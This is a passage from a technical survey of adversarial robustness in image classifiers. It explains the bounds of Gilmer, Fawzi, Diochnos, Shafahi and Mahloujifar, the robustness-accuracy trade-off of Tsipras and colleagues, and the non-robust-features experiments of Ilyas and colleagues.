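The boundary of a deep network is hard to describe, so Gilmer and colleagues also studied a "quadratic network", which has one hidden layer, squares the output of each hidden unit and adds up the results. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, its decision boundary has the equation

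α1·z1² + α2·z2² + … + α500·z500² = 1

This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin. The network labels a point "inner" when the sum is below 1 and "outer" when it is above 1. Where the inner sphere crosses the first axis, z1² is 1 and the other coordinates are zero, so the sum equals α1 and the network mislabels the point if α1 is greater than 1. Where the outer sphere crosses the same axis, z1² is 1.69, so the network mislabels that point if α1 is less than 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The same limits apply to the coefficient for every other axis, and the network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

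Training on a continuous supply of new points produced a perfect network. A network trained on a fixed set of a million points again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong. The first version of the paper gives 394 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹. The text of the revised version gives 325 and 10⁻²⁰, but one of its captions still has the older figures. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs, since a caption in the first version mentions 100,000 training points instead of a million.

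A network with so many wrong coefficients can still be extremely accurate because no single axis matters much at a random point. On the inner sphere each squared coordinate averages 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, and those that are too large offset those that are too small. If the coefficients followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about half of them would be wrong. The normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues used gives an error rate on the inner sphere of about 10⁻¹⁸ in this case, though they caution that it may be inaccurate for such rare events. An attacker can easily find these errors by moving a point towards an axis with a wrong coefficient.

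Ordinary training does not protect against this. In one experiment, training began from a network with 500 correct coefficients. The average loss on test data fell further, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. A network that is too small to be perfect can also appear perfect. With 1,000 hidden units in 2,000 dimensions, at least half of the coefficients must be zero, so the network must mislabel some of the outer sphere. Its estimated error rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

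### Spherical caps

Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the mean distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. The limit depends only on the number of dimensions and the share of the sphere that the classifier mislabels. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a type of theorem that relates the size of a set to the size of its boundary or surroundings. The best-known example is that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all plane figures with a given area. The corresponding figure on a sphere is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. For a given error rate, the mean distance to the nearest error is therefore greatest when all the errors lie in one cap.

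To find the distance to a cap, let the first coordinate measure height above the equator. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and a random point has a typical height of about 1/√n. For n = 500 this is about 0.045, while the poles are at heights of 1 and −1. So in high dimensions, nearly all of the sphere is in a thin band around the equator.

Heights follow a normal distribution closely, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere contains the highest 1% of points, which begin 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. In 500 dimensions the edge of this cap is at a height of 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104, and a typical point near the equator needs to move only about that far to reach it. In general,

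mean distance to the nearest error ≤ approximately Φ⁻¹(1 − error) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. (An appendix to the paper has an extra factor of √2 in the distance, but the geometry does not call for it and the paper's own plotted curve leaves it out.) The table gives the limit for several error rates.

| Error on the inner sphere | Largest mean distance, 500 dimensions | Largest mean distance, 5,000 dimensions |
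|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| One in a million | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One in a billion | 0.27 | 0.08 |

A classifier in 500 dimensions with a 1% error rate must make about 6,000 times fewer errors to double the maximum possible distance to the nearest error. Mathematicians call the underlying phenomenon concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that holds a non-negligible share of it.

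The theorem explains much of what Gilmer and colleagues observed, but not all. They tested three kinds of network, including one with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters, at stages of training when errors were still frequent enough to measure. All three came close to the theoretical limit, so their errors were nearly as far from a typical point as their error rates permitted. The first network's error rate was too low to measure, but zero errors in 10 million points on the inner sphere suggest a rate below about three in ten million. At that rate the limit is a distance of 0.22, and they measured 0.18. If the true rate was much lower, the limit was higher and the network fell further short of it.

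### Robustness that requires accuracy

Gilmer and colleagues described their result as a trade-off between test error and the distance to the nearest error, but it does not force a designer to choose between accuracy and robustness. A classifier on the spheres can keep its errors far from typical points only if it makes very few of them. In 500 dimensions, the mean distance to the nearest error can exceed 0.15 only if the error rate on the inner sphere is below about 0.04%. Tsipras and colleagues described the opposite relationship a few months later, in which robustness reduces accuracy. The result also differs from the 2015 bounds, in which the upper limit on robustness rose with the error rate.

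High accuracy is necessary for robustness here but not sufficient, because a classifier's few errors may be scattered rather than concentrated in a cap. Głuch and Urbanke showed that an accurate classifier can still be used to build a robust one. Their method randomly divides the space into cells smaller than the gap between the classes, then gives every point in a cell the label that the original classifier assigns most often to data from that cell. This majority vote corrects isolated errors. On the spheres, the new classifier's expected robust error is at most twice the original's standard error, plus a term proportional to the perturbation size times the number of dimensions. In high dimensions, the extra term makes this guarantee useful only for very small perturbations.

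Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, found a method that learns to separate the spheres robustly with a modest number of examples. It uses the distances between random points, which in high dimensions depend almost entirely on which spheres the points are on. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and two on different spheres about 1.64. The method connects two training points in a graph if they are less than 1.49 apart. This links nearly all points on the inner sphere to one another and leaves nearly all points on the outer sphere unconnected. The method adds a new point to the graph by the same rule and computes the point's features from its position there, using the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph.

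An attacker who moves the new point by up to 0.0375 changes each of its distances by at most that much, which is too little to move a distance of 1.64 or 1.41 across the 1.49 cutoff, so the connections stay the same. Garg and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the features take one value on the inner sphere and another on the outer sphere, except for a fraction of points that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Any simple classifier can then use the features to tell the spheres apart. However, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example fails on the outer sphere, because the points there are closer to the inner sphere than to one another.

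Their result is consistent with the theorem, which allows distant errors if they are rare enough. But it weakens any claim that the spheres are an inherently hard problem. A method suited to the spheres' geometry solves it, as does a simple comparison of lengths, so the networks' failure comes from how they learned. Gilmer and colleagues stressed that if a similar theorem held for real data, defence would still be possible but would require better generalisation.

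### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a less specific assumption about the data. They supposed that each image comes from a generative model g, a function that turns a list of d random numbers into a picture. The list, known as the latent vector z, consists of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change in z makes only a small change in the picture. In the simplest case, some constant L satisfies

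‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

for all z and z′. The classifier may be any function that assigns no label to more than half of the images. Robustness here is the distance from an image to the nearest one with a different prediction, as in label-free stability.

The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution, in which half-spaces play the part of caps. Suppose there are two equally common labels. The division of the latent space that keeps most vectors furthest from the boundary is a flat one through the origin. A vector is within a distance t of this boundary if one of its coordinates, measured at right angles to the boundary, lies between −t and t. This happens for 68% of vectors when t is 1 and for 95% when t is 2. Any other equal division, however complicated, puts at least as many vectors within that distance. Smoothness then guarantees that a latent step of length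 t changes the picture by at most L·t. For any number of labels, provided that none covers more than half of the images, Fawzi and colleagues derived the bound

share of images with robustness of at most η ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)² / 2)

For η = 2L, this is 83% of the images. To judge whether 2L is small, they scaled the pictures so that their average norm matched that of the latent vectors, about √d. If L is 1, the perturbation is about 20% of the norm of a picture when d is 100, but only 2% when d is 10,000. More images are vulnerable when there are more classes. A latent step of length 1 is enough to change the prediction for 68% of images with two equally common labels and 89% with ten.

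This argument considers only perturbed pictures that the generator can produce. An attacker who can also use other pictures may need a smaller change to alter the prediction. Fawzi and colleagues showed how to modify a classifier so that this change must still be at least half as large as the one needed when the attacker is limited to generated pictures. For any input, the modified classifier finds the nearest picture that the generator can produce and returns the original classifier's label for it. Predictions on generated pictures therefore stay the same.

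The bound does not include accuracy, and it applies to the ground truth as much as to a neural network, since both divide the images into classes. Under its assumptions, most images are therefore close to an image of a different true class. The authors accepted this consequence, which implies that either small perturbations can fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions. They suggested that generators for complex images should have few dimensions or be non-smooth, for example by using a separate function for each class.

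Another theorem in the same paper states that if two classifiers rarely disagree, most images have a small perturbation that changes both predictions. Fawzi and colleagues presented this as an explanation of why adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. But the theorem also applies when one classifier is an accurate network and the other is the ground truth. The perturbation then changes the true class along with the prediction. Unlike in an ordinary adversarial example, the new prediction may be correct.

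### Bits and other concentrated spaces

Diochnos and colleagues, whose comparison of definitions appeared the same year, used the true-label notion instead. Their inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the attacker may flip a limited number of bits. The classifier and the ground truth can be any functions. Gourdeau describes the result as being about an attacker's ability to magnify a classifier's existing error.

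In this space, the set of a given size with the fewest strings near it is again a ball, such as all strings with at least a certain number of ones. The number of ones in a random string has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. If the error set contains the 1% of strings with the most ones, it begins about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.16√n ones above n/2. Half of all strings have at least n/2 ones, so an attacker who can flip about 1.16√n bits can turn any of them into an error. For any other error set of the same size, at least half of all strings are also within that distance of an error. In strings of 10,000 bits, about 116 flips raise the risk from 1% to at least 50%, and twice as many raise it to about 99%.

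The argument applies only if the classifier misclassifies some inputs. If it agrees with the ground truth everywhere, its risk stays at zero however many bits the attacker flips. Like the theorem on spheres, the bound therefore implies that a robust classifier must be very accurate. It is more general in one respect, because flipping bits may change the true label, which the attack on the spheres could not do.

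In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) extended this result to normal Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces that become rapidly more concentrated as the dimension grows. Spheres and strings of independent bits are examples. Any classifier with a constant error rate in such a space is vulnerable to perturbations that are small compared with the size of the space. For example, if each input has n independent parts, changing a number of them proportional to √n is enough to cause an error. The result again uses the true-label notion, so the ground truth is never vulnerable.

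These theorems prove that nearby errors exist, but an attacker still has to find them. Gourdeau describes a later, efficient attack by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody for inputs with independent parts. It uses only the classifier's answers and changes a number of bits proportional to √n. However, in 2020 Sanjam Garg and co-authors constructed a problem in which an attacker with unlimited computing power can defeat a classifier but an efficient attacker cannot, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

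### Densities in a cube

Shafahi and colleagues (2019), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered data on a sphere or in a cube whose classes are not too tightly packed. The cube is a natural model for images, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Let V be the highest density of a class, measured relative to an even spread over the whole cube, so that a class spread evenly over half of the cube has V = 2. Choose a class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. The isoperimetric inequality for the cube then gives

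share of the class with no robust error ≤ ½ · V · exp(−π·ε²)

where ε is the perturbation size in ℓ2 distance and robust errors follow the stability notion.

With V = 2 and ε = 1, at most about 4% of the class is robust. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels, but the typical distance between two random points in the cube grows with that number. For 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST image, the distance is about 11.4, so a perturbation of length 1 is fairly small.

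Real images, though, occupy only a minute part of the cube, since almost every random combination of pixel values looks like noise. Suppose each pixel of a class can take only half of its possible range. The class then fills 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, and V is at least 2⁷⁸⁴. The bound is uninformative until ε exceeds about 13, which is more than the distance between two random points. Under this theorem, therefore, high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable only if the data are also spread widely enough through the space.

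### Is the correct function vulnerable?

All these proofs start from a set of inputs and show that most other inputs are close to it, but the set differs. Some proofs use the inputs that the classifier mislabels, a set that is empty if the classifier always matches the ground truth. Others use the inputs that receive a different label, which exist for any classifier that assigns more than one label.

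| Result | Assumption about the data | Set close to most inputs | Does the ground truth count as vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over two spheres | Errors on the same sphere | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues (2018) | Smooth generator with normal latent vectors | Inputs with another prediction | Yes |
| Diochnos and colleagues | Uniform random bits | Errors | No |
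| Shafahi and colleagues | Limited density on a sphere or in a cube | Inputs with another prediction | Yes, if the density is low enough |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Normal Lévy family | Errors | No |

A theorem that applies even to a classifier that makes no errors is mainly about the data. It shows that inputs of different classes lie close together, or that the true boundary passes near most of the data. This would be surprising for photographs of cats and lorries, so it is good evidence against the theorem's assumptions in that case. The other theorems concern errors in the ordinary sense and do not apply to a classifier that makes none. Gilmer's theorem fits either notion of error, because the attack on the spheres cannot change the true label. This may be why Diochnos and Gourdeau classify it differently.

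### Tests on real images

Gilmer and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that their theorem applies to real images. They looked for a set in the space of MNIST images that contains about 1% of the digits but is as far as possible from the rest. Finding a distant set would show that sets of that size need not be close to most digits. They found the direction along which the digits vary most and took all the points beyond a cut-off in that direction, chosen so that the set contained 1% of the training images. The set also contained 1% of the test images, and the mean ℓ2 distance from the test images to the set was 6.59.

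For comparison, an ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and a mean distance of 1.3 to the nearest error. Mądry's adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0, although the true distance was probably smaller because attacks can miss the nearest error. The constructed set proves that an error rate of 1% alone cannot explain why the errors of ordinary networks are so close, even though it is not the error set of any real classifier. It also leaves considerable room for greater robustness on MNIST without higher accuracy.

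The digits differ from the spheres because they vary much more in some directions than in others. A sphere looks the same from every direction, so every cap of a given size is, on average, equally far from a random point. On MNIST, most of the variation is in the first 100 or so directions. A cut across one of the remaining directions gave the opposite extreme, a set that contained only 0.01% of the digits but was at a mean distance of 0.084 from them. A classifier that depends on such low-variance directions can be very accurate and still have errors next to nearly every image.

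Fawzi and colleagues tested their bound on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They trained a generator with 100 latent dimensions on each data set, estimated each generator's smoothness, and compared the bound with the size of the perturbations an attack needed. The table gives the distance within which the prediction changes for a quarter of the images. Distances in the third column are fractions of the latent vectors' average norm, and those in the last two columns are fractions of the images' average norm.

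| Data set and classifier | Standard error | Latent step | Perturbation to another generated image | Any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: upper bound | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| LeNet | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10: upper bound | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

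In the latent space, the networks' robustness is within a factor of about two to five of the bound, so isoperimetry roughly predicts how large a latent step they can withstand. In the image space, the bound is far too loose to explain their weakness. An attacker can fool the ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a change 1/500 the size of the bound, and the adversarially trained one with a change 1/50 its size. Part of this gap may come from the smoothness estimate, which has to allow for the largest changes the generator makes. Even so, the theorem does not rule out much more robust classifiers.

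Garg and colleagues looked for a link between geometry and vulnerability differently. They formed 45 small data sets, one for each pair of MNIST digits, and trained a network on each with PGD. From a graph of the distances between images, they calculated a bound on how much their spectral features could change under attack. After they removed one outlier, the bound had a correlation of 0.52 with the networks' error under attack. The geometry of a data set seems to affect how robust a network becomes, but the bound leaves much of the variation in error unexplained.

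In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues measured concentration in image data directly by searching for sets that contain a chosen share of the images and have as few others as possible nearby. The MNIST construction follows the same principle, but they applied it to several benchmarks and to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. They also proved that their estimates approach the true concentration as the number of samples and the complexity of the permitted sets increase. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the search by using half-spaces and found even less concentration. Both studies concluded that trained classifiers are considerably more vulnerable than concentration alone would make them. For these benchmarks and perturbation sizes, most of the vulnerability must therefore come from the classifiers and the way they learn.

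## May 2018: the argument that robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that making a classifier robust can make it less accurate on ordinary images. They constructed a problem in which every highly accurate classifier is easy to attack, and proposed that something similar happens with real images. This challenged the hope that, if classifiers are vulnerable because of how they learn, better training could make them robust without reducing accuracy. Many researchers had even expected adversarial training to improve accuracy on ordinary images, because they saw it as an extreme form of data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images. Szegedy and colleagues had seen such an improvement in their first experiment on MNIST.

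### One strong feature and many weak ones

The problem has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features. The first feature is strong and equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each independently follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number.

Suppose that p is 0.95, d is 900 and η is 0.1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 0.033. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier that copies the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

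An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 (an ℓ∞ limit of 2η) can subtract 0.2y from each weak feature, which moves the mean of their average from 0.1y to −0.1y. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, and a change of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign, so the classifier that copies its sign is still right 95% of the time.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
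|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Bayes-optimal | 99.95% | at most 0.6% |

The Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses all the evidence, follows the average unless the average is within about 0.016 of zero, in which case it copies the strong feature. It makes fewer than half as many errors as the averaging classifier but is almost as easy to attack.

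The collapse depends on the perturbation size. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.05, the averaging classifier would still be right 93% of the time. But with more weak features, the classifier can be just as accurate at a smaller η, and a smaller attack then defeats it. With 90,000 weak features, η can be 0.01, and the attacker needs to change each feature by only 0.02. This is the same accumulation of many tiny changes that Goodfellow and his co-authors described for linear functions.

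The weak features have the same role as brightness in the line images of Fawzi and colleagues. Tsipras and colleagues point out that brightness was faint but perfectly reliable, whereas each weak feature here varies widely and is a poor predictor of the label by itself.

### The theorem and its proof

The example might reflect a poor choice of classifiers, but Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes the conflict. If a classifier's standard accuracy is 1 − δ, then against an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of at least 2η

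robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

The proof uses only the attack already described, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves the strong one alone. After this attack, the weak features of an input labelled +1 have a mean of −η, the same as those of an unperturbed input labelled −1, and the reverse holds for inputs labelled −1.

Divide the unperturbed inputs into two groups. In a share p of them, the strong feature agrees with the label. In the remaining share, 1 − p, it has the wrong sign and conflicts with the weak features. Let e1 be the classifier's error rate on the agreeing inputs and e2 its error rate on the conflicting ones. Then

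δ = p·e1 + (1 − p)·e2

The attack makes an agreeing input look exactly like a conflicting input of the other class. The classifier labels such an input with the sign of its strong feature with probability e2. For a genuinely conflicting input that answer is an error, but for the attacked input it is correct. Accuracy on the attacked agreeing inputs is therefore e2. By the same reasoning, accuracy on the attacked conflicting inputs is e1, which gives

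accuracy under attack = p·e2 + (1 − p)·e1

Multiplying δ by p/(1 − p) gives p·e2 + e1·p²/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy is measured under the worst attack, so it can be no higher than the accuracy under this one.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

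More data would not remove the trade-off, because the proof holds even for a designer who knows the probabilities exactly. Schmidt and colleagues gave a different explanation at the time, in which robust classifiers need more training examples but eventually become as accurate as any other. The result also differs from the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, where a classifier that makes no errors is also robust. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features are genuine evidence about the label, and the proof involves no fitting to a finite sample. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *Position*, a paper on conflicts between the aims of trustworthy AI, when they cite the result as a case of "overfitting on spurious signals".

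The result depends much more on p. If p is 1, the factor p/(1 − p) is infinite and the theorem places no limit on robust accuracy. The strong feature then gives perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at any perturbation size below 1. For any p, a designer in this model never has to give up more than 1 − p of standard accuracy, because the strong feature alone achieves p. The conflict is therefore severe only for a designer who insists on the last few per cent of standard accuracy. A real task has this conflict only if the robust evidence in its inputs leaves some labels undetermined. The theorem also relies on the stability notion, a choice that critics later questioned.

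### Why ordinary training chooses the weak features

A robust classifier with 95% accuracy exists in this problem, but ordinary training does not find it. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier with weights w and a loss of

max(0, 1 − y·(w·x))

The loss is zero when the classifier is right by a large enough margin, and it grows steadily as the margin shrinks below that level. They assumed that p is at most 0.975, η is at least 4/√d and the weights have a norm of 1. The trained classifier then has a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1% at a perturbation size of 2η.

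This happens because the weak features together identify the label so well. By symmetry, the classifier gives them all the same weight, so we can replace them with their sum divided by √d, which has a mean of 4y and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only this sum has an average loss below 0.0004. One that relies mainly on the strong feature is penalized whenever that feature is wrong, so its average loss is above 0.016 · (1 − p), which is at least 0.0004 for any p up to 0.975.

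Under attack, a weak feature with weight w contributes w(η − ε) to the margin on average, where ε is the perturbation size. This is negative when ε exceeds η, so any weight on a weak feature increases the worst-case loss. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of at least 2η, but less than 1, therefore puts all the weight on the strong feature, and standard and adversarial accuracy both equal p.

Tsipras and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is necessary for robustness in this setting. Their own test on real digits suggests an alternative, which is to remove the weak features. They trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST and compared each pixel's weight with its correlation with the label. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels with almost no correlation. The adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a threshold that depended on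 the perturbation size. On the training images, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, the ordinary classifier had a standard accuracy of 98.4% and an accuracy under attack of 13.7%. For the adversarially trained one, the figures were 94.1% and 76.1%. (The corresponding test figures must contain a mistake, because they show the second classifier doing better under attack than without one.)

They then used ordinary training but gave the classifier only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier. Adding weaker pixels raised its standard accuracy and lowered its robustness, as the model predicts. The results don't match the model exactly because a finite training set also contains accidental correlations. Tsipras and colleagues compare these to the surplus of heads or tails in a series of fair coin tosses. Relying on these correlations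 makes a classifier less robust without improving its accuracy on new images.

### Experiments with deep networks

Tsipras and colleagues trained deep networks on varying numbers of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that merges many classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. With few images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on the other two. With more images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks had lower standard accuracy than the ordinary ones on all three data sets.

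The table gives their results with the full training sets and an ℓ∞ limit on the attacker. Ordinary networks had a standard accuracy of 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10.

| Data and perturbation size | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Adversarial training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 29.45% | 99.36% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.05% | 98.99% | 92.86% |
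| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.00% | 97.37% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Standard accuracy fell as the perturbation size grew, by about 2 percentage points on MNIST and nearly 13 on CIFAR-10 at the largest sizes. There was no loss on MNIST at the smallest size. Training without unperturbed images explained only part of the loss. When half of each training batch was ordinary images, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 79.57% to 84.72%, but accuracy under attack fell from 41.93% to 37.56%.

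These results are what one would expect if photographs contained many weak, fragile features, but they do not show that such features caused the loss of accuracy. The theorem assumes unlimited data, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. A network that is too small or a training method that generalises poorly could also reduce accuracy in this way.

### People as a counterexample

Tsipras and colleagues gave two answers to the objection that people seem to be both accurate and robust, which suggests that a classifier could be too. First, people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Second, even if a perfect classifier exists for some task, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and training that prevents them from using these features would then make them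 less accurate.

The evidence for the first answer is thin, because people make mistakes on these benchmarks for other reasons too. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, and someone who can't tell the breeds apart will do badly however robust their vision is. The second answer is more plausible, but it is a weaker claim. If it is right, today's networks will lose accuracy when they become robust, but the loss may be avoidable.

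### What robust networks respond to

If adversarial training removes fragile features, the features that remain should be closer to those people use. To check this, Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as an image, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. These images looked like noise for ordinary networks but showed the object's edges for adversarially trained ones.

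They also ran PGD with much larger limits than in training, for example an ℓ2 limit of 40 instead of 1 on restricted ImageNet. Attacking an ordinary network produced a noisy version of the original picture. Attacking a robust network often produced something that looked like a member of another class, and blending the original with the result gave a smooth and fairly believable transition between the two. These descriptions rely on visual judgement, and the authors called the work on gradients exploratory. The results do fit their explanation that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to changes that people would also disregard.

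### Features or bugs?

The 2018 theorem assumes that fragile but predictive features exist, and several of the same researchers later set out to show that photographs contain them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label y, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker changes each input, within the limit, to make y·f as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

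In the example with 900 weak features, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.9, which falls to 0.7 under attack. The average of the weak features, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95 under attack. Ordinary training takes into account only usefulness without an attack, so it favors the average.

One of their experiments used an adversarially trained network to remove non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training set. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer produced nearly the same output for both. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. The adjusted image should contain the features that the robust network uses, while any other features come from an unrelated image and don't predict the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary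 way, and repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

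The new network became partly robust without being trained on any adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues inferred that vulnerability comes partly from the data set, not only from the training method. But the new network is far less robust than the one used to make its training images, partly because those images differ from natural ones. At the smaller limit, its accuracy under attack was 62% on test images processed in the same way and 48% on ordinary ones.

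### Learning from wrong labels

In their other experiment, they chose a different class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting images look normal but have the wrong labels. For example, a picture that still looks like a dog is labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this data set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

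| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target is always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Only the perturbations connect these pictures to their new labels, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. A new network could not learn anything from them that works on clean images if they only exploited quirks of one network.

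In the last row of the table, every picture of one class receives the label of the next, so the visible content of a picture predicts the wrong answer perfectly. A network that learned from this content would score close to zero on the original test set. The trained network gave the correct class for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the next class for 16.2%. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to create the perturbations, which should then contain few non-robust features. A network trained on those pictures gave the correct class for 5.8% of the test images and the next class for 65.5%.

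The same features could explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Networks trained on similar data find the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that changes those patterns affects them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the wrongly labelled pictures. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

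*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a series of responses in which other researchers examined these claims. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint robust cues for the target class. He found that, in the version with random targets, such cues could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This weakens the evidence from random targets but barely affects the last row of the table, because any faint cue there has to compete with much stronger visible content.

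Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed how to construct adversarial examples that reflect flaws in one classifier rather than patterns in the data. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features. Their experiments show that such features exist and that ordinary networks use them, but not how much of the vulnerability they explain.

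### Do non-robust features force a trade-off?

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem with two normally distributed classes, whose averages are μ and −μ and whose features vary independently. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. If two features have the same mean but variances of 1 and 0.01, the steadier one gets 100 times the weight. It is more informative, but an attacker who can move both features equally far gains most by moving that one. In a slightly simplified version of adversarial training, they proved that the classifier learns the same means but replaces each variance s by

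s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as the perturbation size grows. If λ is 10, the two variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the steadier feature gets less than nine times the weight of the other. The attacker has less to gain, but these are no longer the most accurate weights, so robustness costs accuracy here too.

However, the same paper describes a very similar problem in which robustness does not reduce accuracy. One feature separates the classes perfectly with a wide gap, and another is also predictive but easy to reverse. Ordinary training uses both features and produces an accurate but fragile classifier. Adversarial training ignores the second feature and produces a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust. Ordinary networks can therefore depend on non-robust features even when they could be just as accurate without them. The experiments with wrong labels show that such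 features exist in photographs, but cannot show that accuracy requires them.

### The superposition account

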